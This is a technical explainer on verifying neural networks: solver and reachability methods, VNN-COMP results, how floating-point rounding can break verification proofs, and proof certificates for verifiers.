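Reluplex, which checked the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Only the ReLUs are nonlinear, so Reluplex at first treats each unit's input and output as unrelated variables. On the small network it might begin with x₁ = x₂ = 0 and h₁ = h₂ = 1, which gives y = 2. This breaks the rule h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), because ReLU(0) is 0. Reluplex changes one of the two values to repair the pair, then adjusts the other variables to match. It splits into the cases "on" and "off" only if the same pair keeps breaking. With the first unit on,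 h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0, so y ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1.5. With the first unit off, the same contradiction appears with the roles reversed. Neither case has a solution, which completes the proof. Delaying splits can save a lot of computation on larger networks, because many units never need one.

Engineers can also hand the whole problem to a commercial optimiser by adding a variable a to each unit, with a = 1 for "on" and a = 0 for "off". For z between −1 and 1, four inequalities then describe the ReLU exactly:

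h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ a, h ≤ z + 1 − a.

The constraints force h = z if a = 1 and h = 0 if a = 0. An optimiser typically starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve but inexact. The largest possible h is then (z + 1)/2, the same upper line as in linear bound propagation. Branching on a is equivalent to branching on the sign of z. α,β-CROWN uses an encoding of this kind for smaller networks.

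NeuralSAT adds conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from the solvers that chip designers use. In the small network, no input turns both units on, so any branch that assumes both are on contains no inputs. When NeuralSAT finds such a conflict in a large network, it records the combination as a rule and skips every later branch that contains it. Plain branch and bound may rediscover the same conflict thousands of times. NeuralSAT uses approximate bounds on the network to check whether a combination is still possible.

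### Reachable sets

A fourth family of verifiers computes a geometric shape that contains every output the network can produce. If every point in the shape satisfies the output condition, the property holds.

One such shape is the zonotope, the set of points that a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors can reach when each vector has a coefficient between −1 and 1. In the small network, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the coefficients. The first unit then receives 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂, and the second receives exactly the negative of that. Because both formulas use the same coefficients, their relation survives. A ReLU would bend the shape, so the verifier encloses it between two parallel lines, z/2 and z/2 + ½, and adds a new coefficient for the position between them:

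h₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ¼ + ¼e₃, h₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/2 + ¼ + ¼e₄.

The sum is y = ½ + ¼e₃ + ¼e₄, which ranges from 0 to 1, the same as the network's true range. On deeper networks, however, the added coefficients accumulate and the shape grows too large.

Star sets are more flexible than zonotopes because they also allow linear conditions on the coefficients. A verifier can cut the input square along x₁ = x₂ by adding the condition e₁ ≥ e₂ to one piece and e₁ ≤ e₂ to the other. The ReLUs are linear on each piece, so two stars describe the reachable outputs exactly. However, finding the largest output of a star requires solving a linear program, whereas a zonotope requires only a simple sum. A network with many unstable units can also produce an enormous number of pieces.

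NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, first runs a fixed number of simulations to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a coarse approximation with star sets, then a tighter one, and finally the exact calculation where feasible. The exact version can return the complete set of inputs that violate a property, which is more useful to an engineer than a single counterexample. For networks too large for star sets, NNV can fall back on a statistical method that gives a probabilistic guarantee rather than a proof.

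### The Lipschitz test

A verifier can sometimes prove local robustness with almost no computation. The margin is the winning class's score minus the highest other score. Suppose the margin is 2 at some input and has a Lipschitz constant of 8, meaning that it changes by at most 8 for each unit of distance. The margin then stays above zero at every distance below 2/8 = 0.25, so the winning class cannot change within that radius. At exactly 0.25, the worst case is a tie.

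The test works better with a tighter constant. An easy way to get a constant is to multiply together the most that each layer can magnify a change. In the small network, if both inputs move by at most δ, the difference x₁ − x₂ moves by at most 2δ, and adding the two units could double that again, so the constant is 4. The true constant is 2, because only one unit is on at a time. Every permitted input is within 0.5 of the centre of the square, where y = 0. With the constant 4 the test gives y ≤ 2 and fails, just as interval bounds do, and with 2 it gives y ≤ 1 and succeeds. If every layer of a deep network made the estimate twice as large as necessary, ten layers would shrink the safe radius about a thousandfold. The test is therefore most useful for networks designed or trained to have a small constant.

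### Why exact verification is hard

All the complete methods eventually split into cases, and the number of cases can double with every unit. An ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLU units has 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) patterns of on and off. No known algorithm avoids this growth on every network. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a linear specification is NP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

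Checking a claimed counterexample is the easy half of the argument. Whoever makes the claim can state which units are on and which are off. With those states fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can quickly find a counterexample that matches them or show that none exists.

The other half requires turning a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about networks. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". With true represented by 1 and false by 0, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. The network has one such unit for every clause, and its output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of their outputs, so y₁ is at least 1 only when every clause is true.

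The inputs of a network can also take values such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. A second output, y₂, rules these out. It is the sum over all inputs x of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive everywhere between. The verifier must then prove that no input gives both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. Any counterexample is a solution of the 3-SAT problem, and a proof means that the problem has none. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, along with thousands of other problems for which decades of research have found no efficient algorithm. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built this way from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Their designer knows each answer in advance, so they are useful for finding bugs in verifiers.

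NP-completeness concerns the worst case. In a small neighbourhood of one picture, many units are stable and need no split, so the number of unstable units matters much more for the difficulty of a proof than the total number of units. ReluSplitter demonstrates this by rewriting a network to compute the same function with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to verify. For example, if a unit's input z always lies between 1 and 3, the unit is always on and outputs z. One can replace it with 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), which also equals z, but both of the new units are unstable.

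Better approximations don't remove the difficulty either. Rosen (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, notes that one known reformulation of the problem is exact, but solving it is itself NP-hard. Rosen instead uses a version that takes less computation, and reports bounds that are consistently tighter than those of a standard method and often match the exact answer.

### Training for verifiability

Developers can also make verification easier by changing how they train the network. In ordinary training, the loss measures how wrong the network is on the example inputs. Certified training adds a term that measures how wrong it could be anywhere in the neighbourhood of each example, as calculated by a fast method such as interval bounds. Training then favours weights for which these bounds are tight.

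The small network shows why this reduces accuracy. Suppose the network should compute |x₁ − x₂|, and training can scale its output by a factor w. With w = 1, the network is exactly right and already satisfies y ≤ 1.5, but its interval bound is 2. Training has to reduce w to 0.75 to bring the interval bound, 2w, down to 1.5. The network then returns 0.75 at (1, 0), where the right answer is 1.

For VNN-COMP 2026, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with a current method of this kind. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and TinyImageNet has 200. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy also requires α,β-CROWN to prove, within 1,000 seconds, that no change of up to ε to each pixel value alters the label. Ladner and colleagues give these results for 10,000 images per network:

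| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Regular | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Regular | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Regular | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

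Ordinary training easily exceeds 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so even the guarantee for two brightness steps lowers accuracy considerably. A guarantee for eight steps lowers it to under 58 percent, and the verifier can certify only about a third of the test images.

The wide network for ε = 2/255 labels more images correctly than the regular one, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. It isn't necessarily less robust. If every undecided image were safe, its certified accuracy would be 74.6 percent, against 72.6 percent for the regular network. Verification, as well as training, has become a bottleneck, and a developer who chose between these networks by certified accuracy would partly be measuring the effect of the verifier's time limit.

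### Results from the competitions

VNN-COMP runs all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for each wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each set of problems gets 100. Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 16 regular sets in 2025, so the maximum score was 1,600. In July 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 regular sets, which raised the maximum to 2,400.

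| Tool | Main method | Score 2025 | Score 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes and star sets, branch and bound | – | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | Constraint solving with learned clauses | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
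| Bright | Linear bounds, branch and bound | – | 1,000.5 |
| n2v | Star sets and zonotopes | – | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds without splitting | – | 665.3 |
| ACT | Abstract bounds, branch and bound | – | 650.3 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation | 593.3 | 450.8 |
| Agate | Interval bounds with input splitting | – | 0 |

The scores partly reflect how many kinds of network a tool supports and how reliable its code is. Bright entered only 11 sets, and Agate scored zero partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. SobolBox estimates the range of outputs from samples, so its report that a property holds is a well-informed guess, not a proof.

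α,β-CROWN, which already had the highest score at VNN-COMP (2021), decided 2,575 problems in the regular track of 2025, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. In 2026 it decided 3,164 of 3,373, about 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, vibecheck, is new. A team at Stony Brook University made it in two months by having Claude Code, an AI coding agent, write the program, and it decided 3,108 problems. (Several other tools gave wrong answers, and in 2025 some counterexamples worked on one kind of hardware but not on another.)

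Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a basic baseline, and its results give an idea of how much the sophisticated methods add. It runs a gradient search for counterexamples, then tries linear bounds once, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 percent as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27 percent as many. Finding violations on these problems is comparatively easy, and most of the proofs need branching.

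The 94 percent is not a success rate for networks in general. Proposers choose networks and time limits with current tools in mind, since the limits for one set normally add up to at most six hours. They also remove easy cases, such as the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet images that plain CROWN can verify. The ACAS Xu problems allow a fairer comparison over time because they have stayed much the same. In 2017 they took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

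The largest network in either year is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. α,β-CROWN must have decided at least some of these in 2026, because it scored more than 2,300 points, the most a tool could have reached while scoring nothing on one of the 24 sets. Its total isn't enough to tell how many it decided, or whether they were the single-pixel ones. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Another set has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, whose ranges a verifier can split finely, while the two Vision Transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images have fewer than 80,000 parameters each and are still challenging to verify.

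## Does the proof hold for the program that actually runs?

Most verifiers prove properties of the theoretical model, the network as a function on real numbers. The deployed program computes that function with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so its outputs differ slightly. Suppose a property requires y > 0, and the smallest value of y in the theoretical model is 0.00000001. A proof of the property is correct, but if rounding can lower the output by 0.0000001, the deployed program can still return a negative number. Murray (2026) reports in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that five of the seven tools from VNN-COMP 2025, including α,β-CROWN, assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

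### Rounding and the order of addition

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits, 24 in single precision and 53 in double precision. After each operation, the processor rounds the result to a number it can store. In double precision, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2. If the processor rounds down, 2⁵³ + 1 therefore becomes 2⁵³, and the result of a sum depends on the order of its terms:

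(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

The result can also depend on the precision. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

Every unit of a network adds up many products, often hundreds or thousands. The order of these additions depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs the program handles at once. A graphics processor splits a long sum among parallel threads, so the order can change from one run to the next. One file of weights therefore corresponds to many deployed programs, and some of them can return different outputs for the same input. (A faulty export to another file format can also change the network, but that is an ordinary software bug.)

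*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the outputs of the theoretical model, even though the verifier itself calculates in floating point. A practically sound verifier correctly bounds every output the deployed program can produce. Careful rounding inside the verifier helps with theoretical soundness but doesn't guarantee practical soundness.

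### Inputs at the edge of a certificate

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding can invalidate the certificates of an untampered network. They trained robust image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They certified images with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a commercial optimiser, and then looked for certified images that the deployed program would classify differently after a permitted change.

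Jia and Rinard started their search with an ordinary image that MIPVerify certified as robust, and darkened it until lowering the brightness factor by another 0.0000001 would have lost the certificate. They then used the verifier to find the image in the permitted neighbourhood with the smallest margin between the winning class and its closest rival. This margin was positive in theory but smaller than the typical rounding error. Finally, they made tiny random changes to that image until the program's answer changed.

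They did this for five ways of computing a convolution (the main operation in image classifiers) in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, and found such pairs of images for all five. Each way had its own pattern of rounding errors, so they had to search separately for each one. In one example they examined closely, every ReLU unit kept the same sign while the output fluctuated, which confirms that the fluctuation came from rounding, not from the shape of the function.

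These images are very unusual because each lies almost exactly on the boundary of what the verifier will certify. Jia and Rinard also considered an attacker who supplies the network, as might happen when a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source. With control over the architecture and weights, Jia and Rinard could also make CROWN's linear bounds give wrong results.

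### Errors inside the verifier

Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited the verifier's arithmetic. Szász and colleagues describe the attack as using a network with hidden behaviour and weights that cause numerical errors in the verifier's optimiser. The verifier then fails to find inputs on which the network misbehaves, and wrongly reports that the network is robust.

Szász and colleagues repeated this attack on several verifiers. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use some form of optimisation, missed the hidden behaviour. DeepPoly, DeepZ, GCP-CROWN and the double-precision version of β-CROWN detected it. A verifier that used exact arithmetic would resist this attack, but its proofs would still be about the theoretical model rather than the program that runs.

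### Networks that depend on the machine

Szász and colleagues then proved that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. Their proofs concern the simplest case, a sum of constants, which every network contains. The proofs assume standard floating-point arithmetic with any fixed rounding mode, and a machine that may add the terms in any order.

They first show that interval arithmetic that adds the terms in one particular order always encloses the exact sum. Its lower bound also holds for the deployed program if that order gives the smallest floating-point result of any order, and its upper bound holds if that order gives the largest. If the machine always uses one known order, a verifier can follow it and be practically sound.

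Without that knowledge, the guarantee fails. Szász and colleagues prove that for some inputs and some order of calculation, the verifier's interval misses an output that the machine can produce. Slides from Continental (2026), which has worked with the University of Szeged on this research, give the example of adding 2⁵³, 1 and 1. A verifier that adds the two ones first gets exactly 2⁵³ + 2, and its interval contains only that number. A program that adds each 1 to the large number separately returns 2⁵³, which is outside the interval, because rounding removes the 1 both times.

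The same result holds for the zonotopes in DeepZ and RefineZono. For a sum of constants, the linear bounds of CROWN and DeepPoly reduce to interval arithmetic, so they have the same problem. Sorting the terms doesn't solve it. Szász and colleagues prove that adding them from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, doesn't always give the smallest possible result. They suspect that finding an order that does is NP-hard.

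To test real verifiers, they modified an MNIST classifier so that it behaved normally on some machines and gave wrong answers on others. The switch depended on the precision or on the order of addition, not on the input image. They ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the first 100 test images. A verifier passed if it detected the hidden behaviour every time.

| What changed the network's behaviour | Where the wrong answers appeared | Configurations that passed |
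|---|---|---|
| A precision other than the verifier's | At that precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | In 5 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder to detect | In 1 of 8 environments | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest to detect | In none of the 8 environments | 0 of 10 |

The easy network also gives its wrong answers in exact arithmetic, so a verifier that correctly bounds the theoretical model should detect them, and the network doesn't really test practical soundness. DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono passed on the harder network, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since their theorems rule out any general guarantee for these methods. The hardest network's behaviour never appeared in their environments, but they argue that verifiers should still detect it, because listing every order of operations that a complex machine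 might use is very difficult.

Ordinary testing may not reveal such a network. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, the easy one classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly when it received ten at a time, but only 0.11 percent when it received them one by one. A developer could test it in batches and then deploy it on a robot that processes single camera images, where it would get almost every answer wrong.

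### Disputed counterexamples in the 2025 competition

Differences between machines can change a result even when nobody designed the network to exploit them, as the organisers of VNN-COMP found. Kaulen and colleagues checked each claimed counterexample by running the network on its input in a standard program. Some counterexamples violated the specification on the hardware where the tool had found them, but not on the hardware where the organisers checked them. The organisers had not noticed this in earlier competitions.

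They therefore published two sets of results. The strict rule accepts a counterexample only if the output violates the specification when they run the model on it. The tolerant rule also accepts a counterexample whose output misses a violation by at most 0.000001. The table gives the wrong answers in the regular track under each rule.

| Tool | Wrong answers, strict rule | Wrong answers, tolerance of 0.000001 |
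|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN and nnenum | 0 | 0 |

These numbers count cases where a tool reported that a property holds but the organisers accepted a counterexample, and cases where a tool claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. They don't measure how many proofs rounding has broken. The tolerant rule accepts more counterexamples, so more reports of "holds" are counted as wrong.

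SobolBox's whole increase comes from one set of 1,080 problems about classifying sentences. Under the strict rule, α,β-CROWN earned points for 647 violations in this set, and SobolBox earned points for 795 reports that the property holds. That makes 1,442 scored answers for 1,080 problems, so the two tools earned points for opposite answers on at least 362 of them. Because SobolBox relies on samples, most of its extra errors are probably wrong guesses that went unpenalised under the strict rule.

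CORA's 18 additional errors and NeuralSAT's 12 come from SoundnessBench, where the designers built a counterexample into every problem. A report of "holds" there probably indicates a bug in the verifier, yet the tools earned points for it under the strict rule. Under the tolerant rule, however, a correct proof can count as wrong. This would happen if a property held by a margin of 0.0000005, because some permitted input would come within 0.000001 of a violation.

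The choice of rule also affected the rankings. NNV had the top score on the CIFAR-100 images under the strict rule but scored zero under the tolerant one, and it dropped below nnenum overall. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often rounding invalidates a proof, but they show that a verdict can depend on the machine that checks it.

### Accidents and adversaries

Murray measured the risk more directly, using a Lipschitz certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. This certifier calculates with exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. It also tends to underestimate how robust a network is, so its certificates might have held despite the rounding errors.

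In theory, the proof may not hold for the program that runs. Murray collected 30 false certificates for each of three ordinary image classifiers in single precision. But they involved changes with a Euclidean distance of only about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. Murray also attacked every certified test image, more than 22,000 in all, at the classifiers' standard test distances and found no false certificate. Those distances are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10.

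Accidental failure is therefore very unlikely for networks like these in single precision, because it requires an image extremely close to the limit of what the verifier can certify, and few images are that close. The risk is higher in half precision, which has only 11 significant binary digits. Murray found false certificates there at distances of up to about 0.009, only 16 times smaller than the standard distance for CIFAR-10.

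The risk is much greater if an adversary controls the weights. Murray added to each network large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but greatly magnify the rounding errors. The MNIST network still classified 98.33 percent of test images correctly, compared with 98.40 percent before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but Murray showed that 24 of these certificates were false by finding, for each one, an image within the permitted distance that the program classified differently. The same method gave 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 2.5 and 7.9 percent of the certified images. The true counts could be higher, because the search could have missed some.

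Murray's attack leaves most certificates intact, but the networks that Szász and colleagues built can change almost every answer. An adversary who controls the weights and knows how the network will run should therefore expect to succeed against a verifier that doesn't account for deployment. It is harder for an adversary who controls only the inputs, because they need a certified image that lies almost exactly on the boundary.

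### Bounds that include rounding error

Murray's remedy is to add rounding to the Lipschitz test, which compares the margin at an input with the most it could change nearby. The deployed program has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the theoretical model's constant L and bounds the rounding separately. Let m(x) be the margin that the program computes at input x. Let E₀ be the most that rounding can change the margin at x, and E₁ the most it can change the margin at any input within distance ε. The program's answer is certain to stay the same throughout the neighbourhood if

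m(x) − Lε − E₀ − E₁ > 0.

The argument has three steps. The theoretical margin at x is at least m(x) − E₀. Moving to a nearby input lowers the theoretical margin by at most Lε. At the new input, rounding can lower the program's margin by at most E₁ more. For example, with m(x) = 2, L = 8 and ε = 0.2, the ordinary test leaves 0.4 to spare, so the new test succeeds only if E₀ + E₁ is less than 0.4.

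The certifier calculates these bounds layer by layer. If D is the largest possible error after one layer, the error after the next is at most αD + β, where α is the most that the next layer can magnify an existing error and β bounds the new rounding errors it introduces. The certifier also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

The formula for β uses a standard bound that holds for every order of addition. For the sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, with rounding to the nearest floating-point number, this bound allows an error of about 4, so it covers both possible results, 0 and 1. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the machine-checked version covers only one order of addition.

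The new certifier rejected all the false certificates that Murray had found, and certified nothing on the manipulated networks at the standard distances. The table shows the percentage of test inputs that it could still certify on ordinary networks in single precision. The last column uses extra measurements. Before deployment, a developer can also get tighter bounds on the single-precision error by running the network in double precision and comparing the results.

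| Data | Ignoring rounding | Including rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

On MNIST, the certifier with measurements confirms 99.9 percent of the original certificates, so rounding cannot have broken those. On CIFAR-10, it leaves a much larger share unconfirmed. The size of the network isn't the cause, because the network for 62 classes of characters has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network but loses few certificates. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in a calculation, and CIFAR-10 inputs are much larger relative to the change that the certifier has to allow.

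The method takes only 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, but it certifies nothing in half precision. The theory requires activation functions such as ReLU that a computer can evaluate without rounding, which excludes sigmoid and tanh. It also assumes standard floating-point behaviour. The TensorFlow framework departs from this by replacing extremely small single-precision numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks in a simpler program. The theory doesn't yet cover the specialised routines that combine several operations on a graphics processor.

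ERAN, an older toolkit that includes DeepPoly and DeepZ, also accounts for rounding. Murray found that ERAN's single-precision mode verified almost nothing on four of five networks. Murray describes ERAN as sound for floating-point execution, but Szász and colleagues found that DeepPoly and DeepZ missed hidden behaviour that depended on precision or on the order of addition. Anyone claiming "floating-point soundness" therefore needs to specify the precision and the orders of calculation covered. PyRAT's developers also claim floating-point soundness, but Murray cites PyRAT only as an example of a verifier that handles rounding in its own calculations.

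### Verifying the code or changing the arithmetic

Another approach treats the network as an ordinary program and verifies its floating-point operations one by one. Cordeiro et al. (2025) translated networks into C and assembled NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 verification problems, which they used to evaluate eight existing software verifiers. Such a proof covers the actual sequence of operations, provided that the compiler and processor preserve it.

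However, a proof about floating-point numbers takes far more computation than one about real numbers, so for now these methods are realistic only for small networks. The largest network in the collection has 170,000 parameters, and Murray reports that the verifiers solve few of the problems. FMIPVerify, which adapts the optimisation approach to floating-point numbers, has been limited to even smaller tasks, such as digit images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels.

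Developers can also make the deployed program more predictable by fixing its order of addition, precision and rounding rule. A verifier that follows the same calculation can then be practically sound. This is feasible for a small controller on a single processor, but harder for a large network on a graphics processor, where a fixed order may slow the code. The Continental slides, from February 2026, list two verifiers as upcoming work, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, which are meant to handle changes in the order of addition.

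Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the ordering problem. It represents each number as an integer multiplied by a fixed scale, such as 1/1,000. As long as the integers stay within range, adding them is exact, so 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1 in any order. Multiplications still require rounding, but the size of the rounding error has a known limit. Jia and Rinard recommend networks that use fixed-point arithmetic, often called quantised networks. Szász and colleagues agree that these networks make practically sound verification possible.

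Converting a trained network to fixed point changes its weights and therefore the function it computes. A proof about the original network does not automatically apply to the converted one. The developer has to verify the converted network, including its rounding steps, or prove that its outputs stay close enough to the original's.

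## How can verifiers and model code be proved correct?

When a verifier finds a violation, it supplies a counterexample that anyone can confirm by running the network on it, but when it reports that a property holds, it usually supplies nothing a user could check. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) start from this difference in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. They note that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have about 20,000 lines of code, with complex algorithms that may contain bugs. Anyone who relies on the answer "holds" has to trust that code and several other parts.

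| Part | What it does | A fault that would make "holds" misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter | Converts the trained model into the file that the verifier reads | It records the operations of one sample run and misses a branch that other inputs take |
| Verifier | Bounds the outputs and splits the problem into cases | It skips a case or computes a bound that is too tight |
| Solver | Solves linear problems for the verifier | Because of rounding, it reports that a problem has no solution when it has one |
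| Runtime | Executes the deployed network | A fast library routine computes an operation differently from the verifier's definition |
| Hardware | Carries out the arithmetic | The processor rounds in a way that the proof doesn't allow for |

Competitions expose only some of these faults. The organisers of VNN-COMP usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a tool that wrongly reports that a property holds loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues therefore suggest that the competition should, in the longer term, require every tool to produce a proof that others can check.

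Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, considers it close to infeasible to prove a mature verifier correct, since it is a complex library that runs on several platforms. Developers of general-purpose logic solvers faced the same problem and got around it by having the solver record its reasoning for each answer in a proof certificate, which a much smaller program checks. If the checker accepts the certificate, bugs in the solver no longer matter for that answer.

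### What a certificate contains

The small network with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂ illustrates what a certificate must show. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is y ≤ 1.5. A branch-and-bound proof splits the problem into two cases, one with the first unit on and one with it off. Its certificate must show that the cases cover every input and that neither contains a counterexample.

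Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, gives the evidence for each case as a list of multipliers. With the first unit on, a counterexample would have to satisfy two equations:

x₁ − x₂ − h₁ = 0 and h₁ + h₂ − y = 0,

with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, h₂ = 0, and y at least 1.5. The certificate gives one multiplier per equation, here 1 and 1. Adding the equations with these multipliers gives

x₁ − x₂ + h₂ − y = 0.

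But the left side is at most 1 − 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it can't be zero and this case contains no counterexample. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear equations with bounded variables have no solution. The verifier may need a long search to find them, but the checker only has to add up the equations and compare two numbers.

The claim that h₂ = 0 whenever the first unit is on needs its own justification, which Marabou records as a lemma. The full certificate is thus a tree of case splits, with lemmas along the branches and multipliers at their ends. Marabou builds this tree during the search, adding nodes at every split and a list of multipliers whenever it learns a lemma or closes a case (*Marabou 2.0*, 2024). It can produce these certificates for only some of the features it supports.

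The certificates that Duong and colleagues designed for NeuralSAT and similar verifiers contain much less. They list only the combinations of "on" and "off" that the verifier ruled out. In one example, a network has four hidden units and the certificate lists four combinations:

- unit 4 off;
- unit 4 on, unit 2 off;
- unit 4 on, unit 2 on, unit 1 on;
- unit 4 on, unit 2 on, unit 1 off.

These account for 8, 4, 2 and 2 of the 16 possible patterns, so together they cover every case. The checker confirms this, then combines each entry with the network's equations and uses Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, to determine whether a counterexample is possible.

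This format is compact, and two existing verifiers could produce it after small extensions. However, the checker must solve every case again, and it relies on Gurobi being correct. NeuralSAT also uses Gurobi, so the same numerical error could make both the verifier and the checker wrong. Duong and colleagues suggest running several solvers to guard against this. They support the checking algorithm's correctness with a written argument that assumes a correct solver, and with CrossHair, an automated tool that explores the checker's code only up to a limited depth. This evidence is weaker than their abstract's phrase "proven correct" implies. The checker has about 800 lines, so it is still far easier to inspect than a verifier. Duong and colleagues tested it on 400 problems with 16 networks of up to several thousand units, and report that it clearly outperformed earlier proof checkers.

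### Proof size and the trust that remains

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a certificate grows with the number of case splits, which can be exponential in the number of units. Storing the whole proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network.

Many recorded facts are unnecessary. In the small network, Marabou might derive h₁ ≤ 1 during its search, although the multipliers above never use it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that remove such facts and then look for further dependencies the proof can do without. The best algorithm made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller and reduced checking time by 30 to 88 percent, but it made verification 7 to 20 percent slower.

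A smaller proof can also speed up the search, because clause learning of the kind NeuralSAT uses can draw more general rules from it. If a branch fixes the states of units 1, 5 and 9 but the reduced proof uses only the fact that unit 1 is on, the verifier can skip every other branch with unit 1 on. *Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier built around this idea. The verifier combines Marabou with a standard solver for true-or-false problems and writes its proofs in Alethe, a format that several independent checkers can read.

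Marabou calculates in floating point, so rounding errors can make the multipliers incorrect. Picid tests the multipliers before writing them down. If they fail, it marks the step as an unproved "hole", which a more precise solver can try to fill. Over 99.9 percent of Picid's proofs passed their checks. Picid gave a wrong answer on one problem, but its proof indicated which steps might have caused the error. A verifier without certificates would have returned the same wrong answer with no warning. An incorrect certificate doesn't imply that the property is false. The first version of Marabou's proof system, described in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), produced some incorrect certificates for properties that did hold.

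The Picid experiments used networks of 64 to 1,024 units, with limits of 30 or 90 minutes per problem, 32 gigabytes of memory for verification and 64 for checking the proofs. So certificates aren't yet practical for the largest networks in VNN-COMP. Picid supports only ReLU networks, and it produces no proof for problems that Marabou solves while simplifying the network before the search. That simplification step also has to be trusted.

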